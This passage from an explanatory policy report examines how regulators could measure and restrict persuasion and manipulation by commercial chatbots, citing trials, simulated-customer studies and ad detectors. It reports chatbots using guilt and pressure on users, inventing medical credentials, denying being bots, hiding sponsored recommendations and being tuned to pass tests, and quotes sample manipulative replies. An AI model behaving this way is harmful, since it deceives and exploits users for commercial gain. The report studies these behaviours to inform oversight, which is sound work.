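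Showing fewer notices might slow this down. The runner learns more from a notice that appears only when a payment has affected the answer than from one attached to every shoe. The House bill would instead put a notice on every affiliate link. Repetition could also have a lasting benefit, since people learn about persuasion through experience. A runner who has read many notices about favoured brands may become more careful with chatbots in general, even after they stop reading the notices. Testing this would take a months-long experiment.

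All three of those experiments recruited adults. Children may recognise an ad some years before they understand that its maker wants to sell them something, so a "Sponsored" label may mean little to an eight-year-old. Quoting a system prompt would probably be worse, because companies write these prompts in technical language for a model. A short spoken sentence such as "The shop wants me to get you to choose this one" might work better, but researchers would need to test it. A teenager may understand the sentence and still trust a companion chatbot as a friend. The evidence on adults gives little reason to rely on disclosure alone for children.

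### When users ignore the notice

Disclosure can change what companies do even if customers don't react. When the United States required food labels to list trans fats from 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes, which also helped people who never read a label. A shop that had to publish the line "never mention that Brand A paid" might remove it before any runner saw it.

Labelling ads may also lead companies to move them to the end of a chatbot's answer. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed people pairs of answers that differed only in where the same ad appeared. Across more than 18,000 judgements, an explicit "Sponsored" marker shifted people's preference towards ads at the end. Positions that made an ad easier to notice tended to be less popular. The study recorded stated preferences, not purchases, but a company that wants to keep its users would have a reason to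 put labelled ads below the advice, where users could more easily tell the two apart.

Users may want to act on a notice in ways its designers did not expect. Tang and colleagues found that participants tried to change their privacy settings by asking the chatbot instead of using the disclosure. A useful rule could therefore require chatbots to carry out requests such as "stop using my chats to choose ads" when users type them into the chat.

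Regulators need more detail than users do, so the two can receive different texts. The runner could see one sentence, "The shop has told this assistant to favour Brand A", while the shop files its full instructions and each later change with the regulator. Even if every customer ignored the sentence, an investigator could compare the filed instructions with what the assistant told customers.

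## Can a chatbot's persuasiveness be measured reliably?

A regulator can't tell from a shop's instructions to its chatbot how many customers those instructions sway. Researchers have three main ways to measure this.

The most direct method is a randomised trial on people. Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of a chatbot, then compare what they choose or believe. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their choices almost certainly comes from the chatbot. But trials are slow, and researchers can't ethically test serious harms, such as talking people into ruinous loans.

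A cheaper method uses a second language model to play the customer. This model can hold thousands of conversations overnight, including ones that would be unethical with people. In one test, the chatbot spends five rounds urging a simulated person to eat less meat. The second model answers a questionnaire about that person's intentions after the first round and again after the last.

The third method uses a judge, usually another model, instead of customers. The judge reads the chatbot's text and either scores its persuasiveness or counts manipulative tactics. Judges can agree fairly well with people when assessing arguments. In a check by Dementaviciute and colleagues, a model judge reached the same verdict as human raters on 77 per cent of 211 comparisons. But a pitch that a judge finds persuasive may still not lead customers to buy.

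### How well do models imitate customers?

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with the real people they were meant to represent. The researchers asked 391 British adults for their views on three subjects, including universal basic income and weight-loss drugs, then asked again after the participants had read three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then imitated each participant, using that person's starting views, demographic details and personality scores.

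Five of the six models showed no overall lean. However, all six changed their simulated views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They also gave too many neutral answers and could not predict which comments people would find convincing. The simulations failed when the models had to guess the starting views, even with demographic and personality details. An auditor who wanted to simulate runners would therefore have to survey real runners first.

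Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated customers with real ones, using 2,790 conversations between a sales chatbot and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen took real conversations up to a certain point and had a model write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

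Among customers who never bought, 25.1 per cent of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones. For example, one real parent replied "Busy", but the simulated parent asked "How much?" After a sales pitch, real customers considered a purchase in 45 per cent of cases and simulated customers in 75 per cent. A test that relied on these simulated customers would make pressure look much more effective than it is.

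Chen also tried telling the model that customers could be bored or impatient. This nearly removed the average error, but the simulated versions of actual buyers became too resistant. The study covers one unusual market, and its labels came from a model, so the exact figures may not apply to shoes. Still, simulated customers seem better for finding where an assistant favours Brand A than for estimating how many people will buy it.

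### Nine tests that disagree

In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues published their comparison of nine automated tests on the same fifteen models. They measured how far any two tests agreed by comparing the order in which each ranked the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

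Eight of the tests gave repeatable results, but their average agreement with each other was only 0.25. With fifteen models, a typical model's position therefore differs by about five places from one test to another, compared with about six places between two random rankings. Among the five most capable models, the average agreement was 0.00, so the choice of test largely determined which of them appeared most persuasive.

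One reason is that some models refuse some tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second in four of the five repeatable tests of honest persuasion, but last or second to last in all three repeatable tests of manipulation. It refused every round of a game in which it had to trick another model into saying a codeword, and the researchers scored refusals as zero. Leaving out refused attempts raised the average agreement to 0.34.

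A model can also avoid a task without openly refusing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on a test that asked models to argue for false claims, because it corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the other model 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent for all the models.

General ability also affects the scores. One test of how well models argue for opinions on social and political questions ranked them in nearly the same order as an exam of general knowledge and instruction-following. A pass mark on the opinion test would therefore mostly penalise the more capable models. The false-claims test, however, tended to rank capable models lower because they declined more often.

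Two tests from one laboratory can also rank the same models differently. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ten models tried to reverse another model's opinion and, in a separate test, to manipulate its vote. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate in the first test, 82.2 per cent, and the highest in the second, 94.4 per cent. Rankings also depend on how a test is scored. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came last in the first test when models were ranked by average change of opinion instead of success rate.

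If a law set a maximum success rate of 90 per cent, Doubao would pass the opinion test and fail the voting test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail the opinion test, where it scored 98.8 per cent, but pass the voting test, where it scored 77.4 per cent. Both models could therefore pass if companies could choose the test.

A company might also pass because its model refuses to play a con artist, even though the model would follow a shop's polite instruction to favour Brand A. In the Princeton bookshop, models from five makers were about equally persuasive once they were instructed to sell, so a regulator would have learned little about shopping from a ranking of the underlying models.

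### Do manipulative tactics change more minds?

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro's persuasiveness in a randomised trial of 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The researchers ran separate experiments on public policy, finance and health in each country.

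Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with a chatbot that had a hidden aim. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use particular manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent information.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a campaign. In finance, they could invest a bonus, and in health, they could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictional, but participants did not know that at the time.

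The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows on switching cover only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or chatbot.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot without manipulative instructions | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched preferred investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
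| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

A model judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other version. Despite this gap, the share of people who switched sides was only about three percentage points higher with the manipulative chatbot, a difference that is not statistically significant. The tactic rates are approximate because the judge made many mistakes in borderline cases.

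In health, manipulative instructions clearly raised the share of people who switched, from 41 to 55 per cent. In finance, they made people more likely to strengthen a preference they already had, but did not significantly increase switching. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether more frequent tactics explain the results in health and finance.

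People were less likely to move towards a chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged another group or raised doubts about the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. For instance, the chatbot may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

The chatbots also changed opinions more than spending. In the policy experiments, they raised the share of people who switched sides by about 14 to 18 percentage points compared with the cards. They raised the share who donated by only about 3 points, which is not statistically significant. A shopping audit should therefore record what people buy as well as what they say they prefer.

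Results from one country may not hold in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. However, the researchers pooled the chatbot and card groups here, so the differences may reflect how people in each country respond to the tasks in general, not how strongly the chatbot influences them.

When a language model played the participants, the judge found manipulative tactics about twice as often as in the real conversations. The simulated participants also seem to have changed the chatbot's behaviour.

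### What live chatbots recommend

An auditor can also study the advice that chatbots give to the public, without running a trial. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 117 shopping questions that people had asked chatbots. In September 2026 they put each question three times to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google Search, which sometimes answers with an AI Overview.

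ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79 per cent of the answers where it recommended a product, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini and 2 per cent for AI Overviews. A runner might find "my pick is Brand A" more convincing than a list with Brand A at the top, but the study did not test this.

Asking the same question again often changed which products appeared in the answer. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the number of different products across the two. Two lists of five shoes with two in common would score 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent. The average overlap was 18 per cent for ChatGPT, 29 per cent for Gemini and 42 per cent for AI Overviews. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since the method counts "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, two of ChatGPT's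 answers to the same question differed about as much as an answer from ChatGPT and one from AI Overviews.

One screenshot of ChatGPT recommending Brand A proves little. An auditor needs to ask many different questions, each of them many times. A thousand answers to "which shoes suit flat feet?" would give a precise estimate of how often ChatGPT recommends Brand A in response to that question, but it might recommend Brand A much less often when someone asks about trail running.

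The services also relied on different websites. For the same question, the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini displayed overlapped by only 5.4 per cent on average, and in about three quarters of comparisons they had no website in common. ChatGPT most often cited the technology sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide, and Gemini most often cited PCMag. AI Overviews favoured Reddit and YouTube, and about a third of the sites they displayed belonged to retailers, marketplaces or manufacturers, which have an interest in what people buy. The one-third figure is approximate because a model sorted the websites into these types and the researchers checked only a sample.

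### Why the programming interface gives a different picture

Researchers often test chatbots through an API, a programming interface that lets software send requests directly to a model. They can then choose the model and automate thousands of questions. But consumers use the website or app, where other software may choose a different model, search the web differently or add its own instructions.

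Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API within a third of a second of receiving the consumer website's answer. On average, the two answers shared 12.0 per cent of their source websites for ChatGPT and 14.8 per cent for Gemini. Answers also vary when the same question is asked twice on the consumer website, but the overlap there was about twice as high, at 26.0 per cent for ChatGPT and 29.8 per cent for Gemini.

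The API also changed the mix of sources. ChatGPT cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often through the API, and technology publications more often on its website. An auditor who used only the API would overstate how often ChatGPT cites manufacturers to people using the website. Gemini was 44 percentage points more likely to cite YouTube through the API.

The API does have the advantage of listing all the web pages that ChatGPT's search returned, not just those it cited. The search returned an average of 37 pages for each answer, and the answer cited about three of them. An investigator who checked only the citations for paid reviews would miss most of these pages. Even the full list wouldn't show which pages affected the recommendation.

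### How many people would a trial need?

The size of a trial depends mostly on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of two groups who choose a sponsored product, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, which is the risk of finding an effect when the chatbot has none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size.

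In the Princeton bookshop, 22.4 per cent of people chose a sponsored book from a search page and 61.2 per cent did so when a chatbot actively promoted it. To tell these rates apart, an auditor needs

7.84 × (0.174 + 0.237) ÷ 0.388² ≈ 21.4,

or about 22 people per group. The formula is rough for such small groups, so a careful auditor would recruit a few more.

When the chatbot only listed the sponsored book first, 26.8 per cent chose it. Telling that apart from 22.4 per cent takes

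7.84 × (0.174 + 0.196) ÷ 0.044² ≈ 1,500

people per group. Salvi and colleagues had about 400 per group, so it is no surprise that this difference was not statistically significant in their experiment.

At $10 per participant, the first trial would cost $440 and the second $30,000, excluding prizes and staff. Detecting a rise of one percentage point, from 22.4 to 23.4 per cent, would take about 27,700 people per group and cost more than $550,000. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the cost, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference.

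An audit can detect hard selling with few resources, but detecting a slight bias takes many more. A slight bias still matters when a service has a huge number of users. If 10 million people each make one purchase through a chatbot, a rise of 4.4 percentage points in the share choosing the products it favors redirects 440,000 purchases.

A large provider can detect a slight bias in its chatbot much more cheaply than an outside auditor can, because it already has the users. The field trial of the sales chatbot Javo, for example, covered 14.8 million visitors. A regulator could order a provider to switch off the chatbot's commercial instructions for a random 1 per cent of users and report what those users and everyone else bought. The auditor would still have to verify the company's records, but wouldn't need to recruit 3,000 shoppers.

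### Compared with what?

Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so they could expect people to pick one 20 per cent of the time if the chatbot had no influence. A live shop has no such baseline. If 60 per cent of runners choose Brand A, the chatbot may have persuaded them, but the shoes may also be better, or the brand may have advertised heavily on television.

The DeepMind study shows how much a chatbot's measured persuasiveness depends on what it is compared with. In the health experiments, the chatbot without manipulative instructions seemed slightly less persuasive than the cards. But those cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and they changed more minds than the cards on policy or finance did. Compared with less persuasive cards, the same chatbot might have looked highly persuasive. The cards and the chatbots were both one-sided, so the experiment compared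 two forms of persuasion and had no group that received balanced information.

Comparing a shopping assistant with a version that lacks its commercial instructions solves much of this problem, but both versions would share any preference the model learned in training. The auditor could test for such a preference by describing two invented shoes to the assistant and then swapping their brand names. If the assistant recommends whichever shoe carries Brand A's name, the name is affecting its advice. That wouldn't prove that anyone had paid for the recommendation, since the model might have learned from honest reviews that Brand A's shoes last longer.

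The average effect can be small even when a few people are strongly affected. Suppose an assistant has no effect on 95 per cent of its users but raises the rate of sponsored purchases by 60 percentage points among the 5 per cent who have told it about loneliness or debt. The average rise is 3 points, and an auditor would need about 3,200 people per group to detect it. A few dozen people from the affected group would be enough if the auditor knew whom to recruit.

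Persuasiveness is harder to measure in chatbots that remember their users. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues began each ChatGPT and Gemini test in a new browser profile without logging in, so their results exclude the effects of saved memories and past conversations. An auditor could ask volunteers to shop through their own accounts, though people willing to share months of private chats may not be typical customers.

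The provider might also update the model during the trial, since recruiting 3,000 shoppers can take weeks. The ChatGPT website didn't show the researchers which model had answered them. An auditor therefore needs the provider either to keep one version available throughout or to record which version each participant used.

### Tuning a product to the test

Once a test has legal consequences, companies have a reason to improve their score by any means that works. If the test allowed manipulative tactics in at most 10 per cent of replies, a company with a chatbot like DeepMind's could pass by cutting its rate from 30 to 9 per cent. In the policy experiments, the version with the lower rate changed almost as many minds as the version with the higher rate.

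A test with simulated customers has a different weakness, which is that their messages follow patterns that real customers' messages don't, such as asking for the price when a real person would leave. A company that trained its assistant against a known set of simulated customers could end up with one that sells much harder to real customers than to simulated ones. This could happen without any intent to cheat if the company kept whichever version scored best.

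Auditors can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and by measuring results that customers care about, such as the price they paid and whether the shoes fit. A company that tuned its assistant to do well on those measures would probably make it better.

### What an audit could certify today

An audit could certify the effect of a particular instruction in a particular product. In the earlier invented example, the instruction raised the share choosing Brand A from 24 to 42 per cent. A trial with 750 people in each group would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 13 to 23 percentage points for that rise. The certificate would have to list the version of the assistant, its instructions, the products, the country and the dates.

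To certify that an assistant has little effect, the regulator should set a limit and require evidence that the effect is below it. A finding of no significant difference is not enough, because a company could announce that its assistant was neutral after testing 22 people per group, which is too few to detect most effects. Suppose the sponsored-choice rate is 22.4 per cent without the instruction, and the instruction does nothing. The auditor would need about 860 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points at the 5 per cent level, and about 5,400 per group to rule out a rise of 2 points.

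An auditor with access to the provider's systems can check, without running a trial, whether the system prompt favours Brand A or the ranking software gives weight to commissions. These checks take little work, and their results are harder to dispute than an estimate of how many people changed their minds.

No audit could yet justify giving a model a general label such as "low persuasion". A law could instead set limits for each type of product, such as how much a shopping assistant may increase sponsored purchases, and specify how many people a trial must include.

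## Can forbidden techniques be defined and detected?

A regulator can enforce a limit on sponsored sales without deciding which sentences are manipulative. But a ban on a technique requires the company to know in advance what its chatbot may not write, and somebody has to find the breaches among millions of replies. Simulated authority and intimacy probing are especially hard to ban, because honest advisers also sound knowledgeable and ask personal questions.

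### A false licence, an expert tone and real knowledge

Suppose a runner tells a sports shop's assistant that one heel hurts with the first steps every morning, and asks which shoes to buy. The assistant might give any of these replies:

- "I'm a licensed podiatrist, and I'd put you in Brand A's shoe."
- "Clinically, your presentation calls for rearfoot control. Brand A's shoe is the indicated choice."
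- "Pain like that is often plantar fasciitis, an irritation of the tissue under the foot. A cushioned heel and firm arch support help many people. See a podiatrist if it hasn't eased in a few weeks."

The claim to be a podiatrist is false. The talk of rearfoot control imitates a specialist but gives the runner no reason they could check. The reply about plantar fasciitis uses specialist knowledge, but it explains the advice and says when to see a real podiatrist.

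A test based on wording would forbid only the claim to be a podiatrist. Anyone with a transcript could apply it, but a shop could switch to a clinical tone and perhaps lose few sales. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) cites an experiment in which an authoritative style made people trust a chatbot more. Warning people beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce their trust.

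A test based on purpose would depend on why the assistant talks this way. If the operator wrote "sound like a doctor so that customers accept the price" in the system prompt, the clinical tone is part of a deception. Without such a line, a bad purpose is hard to prove. An operator might write "You are an experienced podiatrist" hoping only for better answers, and the model might then make up a career to match.

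A regulator could also show the replies to customers and ask whether a qualified person had given the advice. If many wrongly said yes to the clinical reply, that reply would fail. The survey should not measure trust alone, because people also trust a good explanation. But companies can't survey customers about every reply before the chatbot sends it, so this test gives them little guidance in advance. Regulators would do better to ban false claims to a qualification outright and use surveys as evidence in ordinary deception cases about tone.

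Models readily invent qualifications when an operator gives them a human role. Diep gave sixteen freely downloadable models the roles of neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner and classical musician, then asked about their expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in 36.2 per cent of answers, compared with at least 99.8 per cent when they had no human role. When Diep asked the "neurosurgeons" how they had acquired their knowledge, they acknowledged being AI in only 3.8 per cent of answers. In one conversation, a model described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

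Asking a chatbot whether it is a bot may not reveal that it is one. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested three models, all now old, that were instructed to keep up a human persona. None of their 300 answers to questions such as "Are you a bot?" admitted it. Both studies measured what models do when instructed to play a person, so they don't show how often real shopping assistants claim false qualifications.

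An operator can reduce the problem with a one-line instruction. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon role, the share of answers that acknowledged being AI rose from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent. Even with the more effective instruction, a third of answers did not acknowledge being AI, and those that did could still claim years of surgical experience.

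It also matters who assigns the role. A user who asks a chatbot to play a surgeon knows the surgeon is fictional, but the runner can't see a system prompt that tells the chatbot to pose as a podiatrist. A rule could therefore allow roles that users request but forbid operators from giving a chatbot a false professional identity without telling the user.

### Needing to know, caring and selling

Suppose the runner wants shoes for a first half-marathon and mentions taking up running after a divorce. The assistant asks, "Have you had any knee or ankle injuries?" The answer affects which shoe it should recommend. It then says, "That sounds like a hard year. Has running helped?" That question has nothing to do with shoes, but a kind salesperson might ask it.

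Suppose another assistant asks the same question about the hard year, and the runner says evenings are lonely. The assistant replies that members of Brand A's running club never feel alone, and that membership comes with the $190 shoe. The shop adds "divorced, lonely in the evenings" to the runner's profile.

The caring question and the one that leads to the sale use identical words, so no test of the wording can tell them apart. A ban on sensitive subjects would stop both, and if it covered health, it would also stop the useful question about injuries.

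A regulator could instead ask whether a different answer to the chatbot's question would change its advice. In a conversation reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), a participant wanted advice about changing jobs, and the chatbot asked for their name and age. The participant later said they had expected questions about their skills. Under this test, the chatbot could ask about skills but not for a name. But the test would also rule out the sympathetic question about the hard year, and a shop could evade it by linking every feeling to a product recommendation.

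A test of purpose works better here than it does for tone, because companies often leave evidence of how they use an answer. Investigators can check whether the assistant used the runner's loneliness to sell something, whether the shop stored that information, and whether the system prompt included an instruction to collect it. If the assistant guesses that someone is lonely and acts on the guess without storing it, the transcript may be the only evidence.

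The effect on users is a less reliable guide. Zhan and colleagues found this when they randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different instructions. An ordinary chatbot had no instruction to collect personal details. Another asked for them directly, and a third gave help before asking. A sympathetic version also validated people's feelings, told stories about others' experiences and promised confidentiality.

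People revealed almost nothing to the ordinary chatbot and the most to the two blunter ones. They told the sympathetic chatbot less than those two, but significantly more than the ordinary one. They trusted the sympathetic and ordinary chatbots about equally. Participants objected to questions or seemed uncomfortable in 33.6 per cent of conversations with the chatbot that asked outright, and in 19 per cent with the one that helped before asking. Nobody reported discomfort with the sympathetic chatbot, though a few people found its stories inauthentic.

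Participants also lied more to the blunt chatbots. In a sample of participants, the researchers confirmed that 40 had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the two blunter chatbots, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one. A rule that relied on users' discomfort would therefore detect clumsy questioning but miss questioning that gets honest answers.

People were also far more likely to give personal details in conversation than on a form. When the researchers used a form to ask for details in return for a more personalised chat, 24 per cent of people gave any, while more than 90 per cent gave some to the chatbots instructed to collect them. However, the most common details were age, hobbies and country, and none of the chatbots tried to sell anything.

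Companion apps have a commercial reason to ask probing questions. In *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026), Browning, a retired Texas judge, explains that these questions prolong chats, which gives the companies more data. Browning also describes a way to penalise misuse without deciding whether a question was sincere. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly because it had not clearly told users what data it collected and why. Rules on the use of answers, such as those in the People-First Chatbot Bill, take a similar approach.

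### How companion apps say goodbye

A forbidden technique is easier to define when it occurs at a recognisable moment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They searched chat logs from three chatbots and found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

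They then had GPT-4o play users on six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then said something like "I think I'll log off now." Two people read the replies to 200 goodbyes on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies contained at least one of six manipulative tactics. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

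The two readers agreed almost every time. But when Smith and colleagues looked for all kinds of manipulative tactics in ordinary advice, their AI classifier barely agreed with human reviewers. Part of the reason may be that people reading a reply to a goodbye know the user wants to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues next tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of the replies below. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read a similar exchange instead of chatting and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

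| Tactic | Reply in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent after the reply | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A polite goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Acting hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
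| Demanding an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretending to restrain the user | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so some replies must have used more than one tactic. Among people who only read the exchange, the group shown no tactic saw a blander goodbye.

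All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the other tactics made some people angry enough to argue. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and about three quarters of users repeated that they were leaving. Many answered politely, even when the companion had pretended to grab them. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

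A companion's hint that it has one more thing to tell the user kept people longest and made them no more likely to want to quit than a plain goodbye did, so customer dissatisfaction may not drive the tactic out. The hint may also escape the law. Oregon's ban on simulated distress covers a companion that acts hurt but not one that uses this hint, though Washington's ban on discouraging breaks might cover it.

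A broader ban on giving users any reason to stay would be a mistake, because it would also block useful reminders such as "Before you go, your return window closes tonight." A better rule might let a chatbot mention something important once, as long as it gives the information immediately instead of hinting at it to keep the user talking.

An extra minute or so in an app does most adults little harm, and the experiment did not measure purchases. The tactics could do more harm to someone who hears them every night or has become attached to the companion.

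### Almost every answer contains persuasion

A general ban on persuasive techniques would cover nearly everything a chatbot writes. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. In most of their analysis, the models had not been told to persuade. They used one of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to search the replies for 40 techniques, and it found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657.

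The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9 per cent of replies. Under the labelling instructions, explaining how nicotine patches gradually reduce cravings counts as a logical appeal. Asking a smoker why they are thinking about quitting also counts as a technique. In conversations about mental health, 53.1 per cent of replies contained encouragement. People use these techniques too, and the same search found at least one in 63.4 per cent of popular Reddit comments on the same topics.

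The exact rates are doubtful. When Poungpeth and colleagues checked the labelling model, human readers had also found only 58.3 per cent of the techniques it named. But a ban this broad would still cover a shop assistant who explains why arch support helps.

With instructions to persuade, the share of chatbot replies that encouraged users to think for themselves, through questions or remarks, fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7 per cent. An auditor could look for a similar drop by comparing a shopping assistant's replies with and without its commercial instructions. A list of forbidden phrases would not reveal the drop, because the evidence is the absence of such encouragement.

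### Can software find hidden sales pitches?

*Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) tested how well programs could sort 630 conversations written by a language model into three equal groups: those in which the assistant recommended a product because the user asked, those in which it did so unasked, and those in which it recommended nothing. GPT-4, given one example of each kind, sorted 86.4 per cent correctly. A much smaller program sorted 78.6 per cent correctly and could potentially run on the user's own device, so private chats would not have to leave it.

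But these labels depend on whether the user asked for a recommendation, not on whether anyone paid for it. If the runner asks for a shoe and the assistant picks Brand A because of a secret payment, the correct label is "solicited". A reflective vest that the assistant suggests unasked, because the runner mentioned training at night, is "unsolicited" even if no money is involved. Even a perfect score on this test would not show that a system can detect paid recommendations, so a regulator would still need the contracts.

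In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) studied ads in the answers of AI search services. They trained seven detectors on a dataset of these answers, some of which contained ads inserted by language models. They then rewrote the ads as an advertiser trying to evade detection might, making them open or covert, and factual or emotional. Covert ads were generally harder to find than open ones, and factual ads were often harder than emotional ones.

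The best detector found 99.8 per cent of ads in the original style and at least 98.8 per cent in each new style. The detection rate of a simpler detector, of a kind that could more easily run on a phone, fell from 91.4 to 43.0 per cent on covert factual ads written by newer models. These results may overstate how well the detectors work, because the ads were separate passages inserted into finished answers. A system prompt that favours Brand A can affect the whole reply, for example by making a remark about Brand B lukewarm, and the study did not test whether detectors can find this kind of influence.

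### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies and 1 per cent of them, or 1,000, break a rule. A detector catches 90 per cent of these, which is 900. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,000, which is 4,950. Only about 15 per cent of its 5,850 flags are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of replies that break the rule, *c* the share of violations that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent replies that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

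*pc* ÷ [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The table applies this formula to figures calculated from Heineking and colleagues' results, supposing that 1 per cent of replies contained a hidden ad.

| Detector and type of ad | Ads caught | Innocent replies flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detector, original style | 91.4% | 5.3% | 15% |
| Simple detector, covert factual ads from newer models | 43.0% | 5.3% | 8% |
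| Best detector, original style | 99.8% | 0.2% | 82% |
| Best detector, covert factual ads from newer models | 98.9% | 0.2% | 82% |

Almost one in five flags from even the best detector would be wrong, so automatic fines would be unfair. Software is still useful for choosing which replies people should read. At a minute per reply, checking all 5,850 flags in the invented example would take less than 100 hours and find 900 violations. Reading all 100,000 replies would take almost 1,700 hours.

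A detector's flags are also more likely to be right where violations are common. If the hypothetical detector worked equally well on companion apps' replies to goodbyes, and 37.4 per cent of those replies were manipulative, about 91 per cent of its flags would be right.

### Samples and complaints

Reviewers can estimate how often a company breaks a rule by reading a random sample of replies, which also lets them count violations that software misses. If 1 per cent of replies break the rule, a reviewer who reads 300 chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. A reviewer who reads 2,000 will find about 20, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 per cent. Reading 300 replies flagged by the detector would turn up about 46 violations, but it wouldn't reveal the overall rate.

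Regulators can test for some techniques by posing as customers, without reading anyone's private chats. They can ask a shopping assistant where it studied medicine to see if it claims false credentials, or say goodbye to a companion chatbot 200 times to see if it pressures them to stay. Intimacy probing is harder to test because an investigator can see the questions but not what the company does with the answers. To find that out, a regulator needs the company's records and perhaps a sample of real conversations, and reading those conversations would itself invade users' privacy.

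Complaints work well against a chatbot's false claim to hold a licence, since the user can send in the sentence as evidence. They are a poor way to find techniques that people don't mind or notice, such as the hint at the end of a chat or sympathetic questions. They can also come too late. Browning describes a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems who died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman. His family only later discovered that she was a chatbot.

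### Would bans make chatbots colder and less useful?

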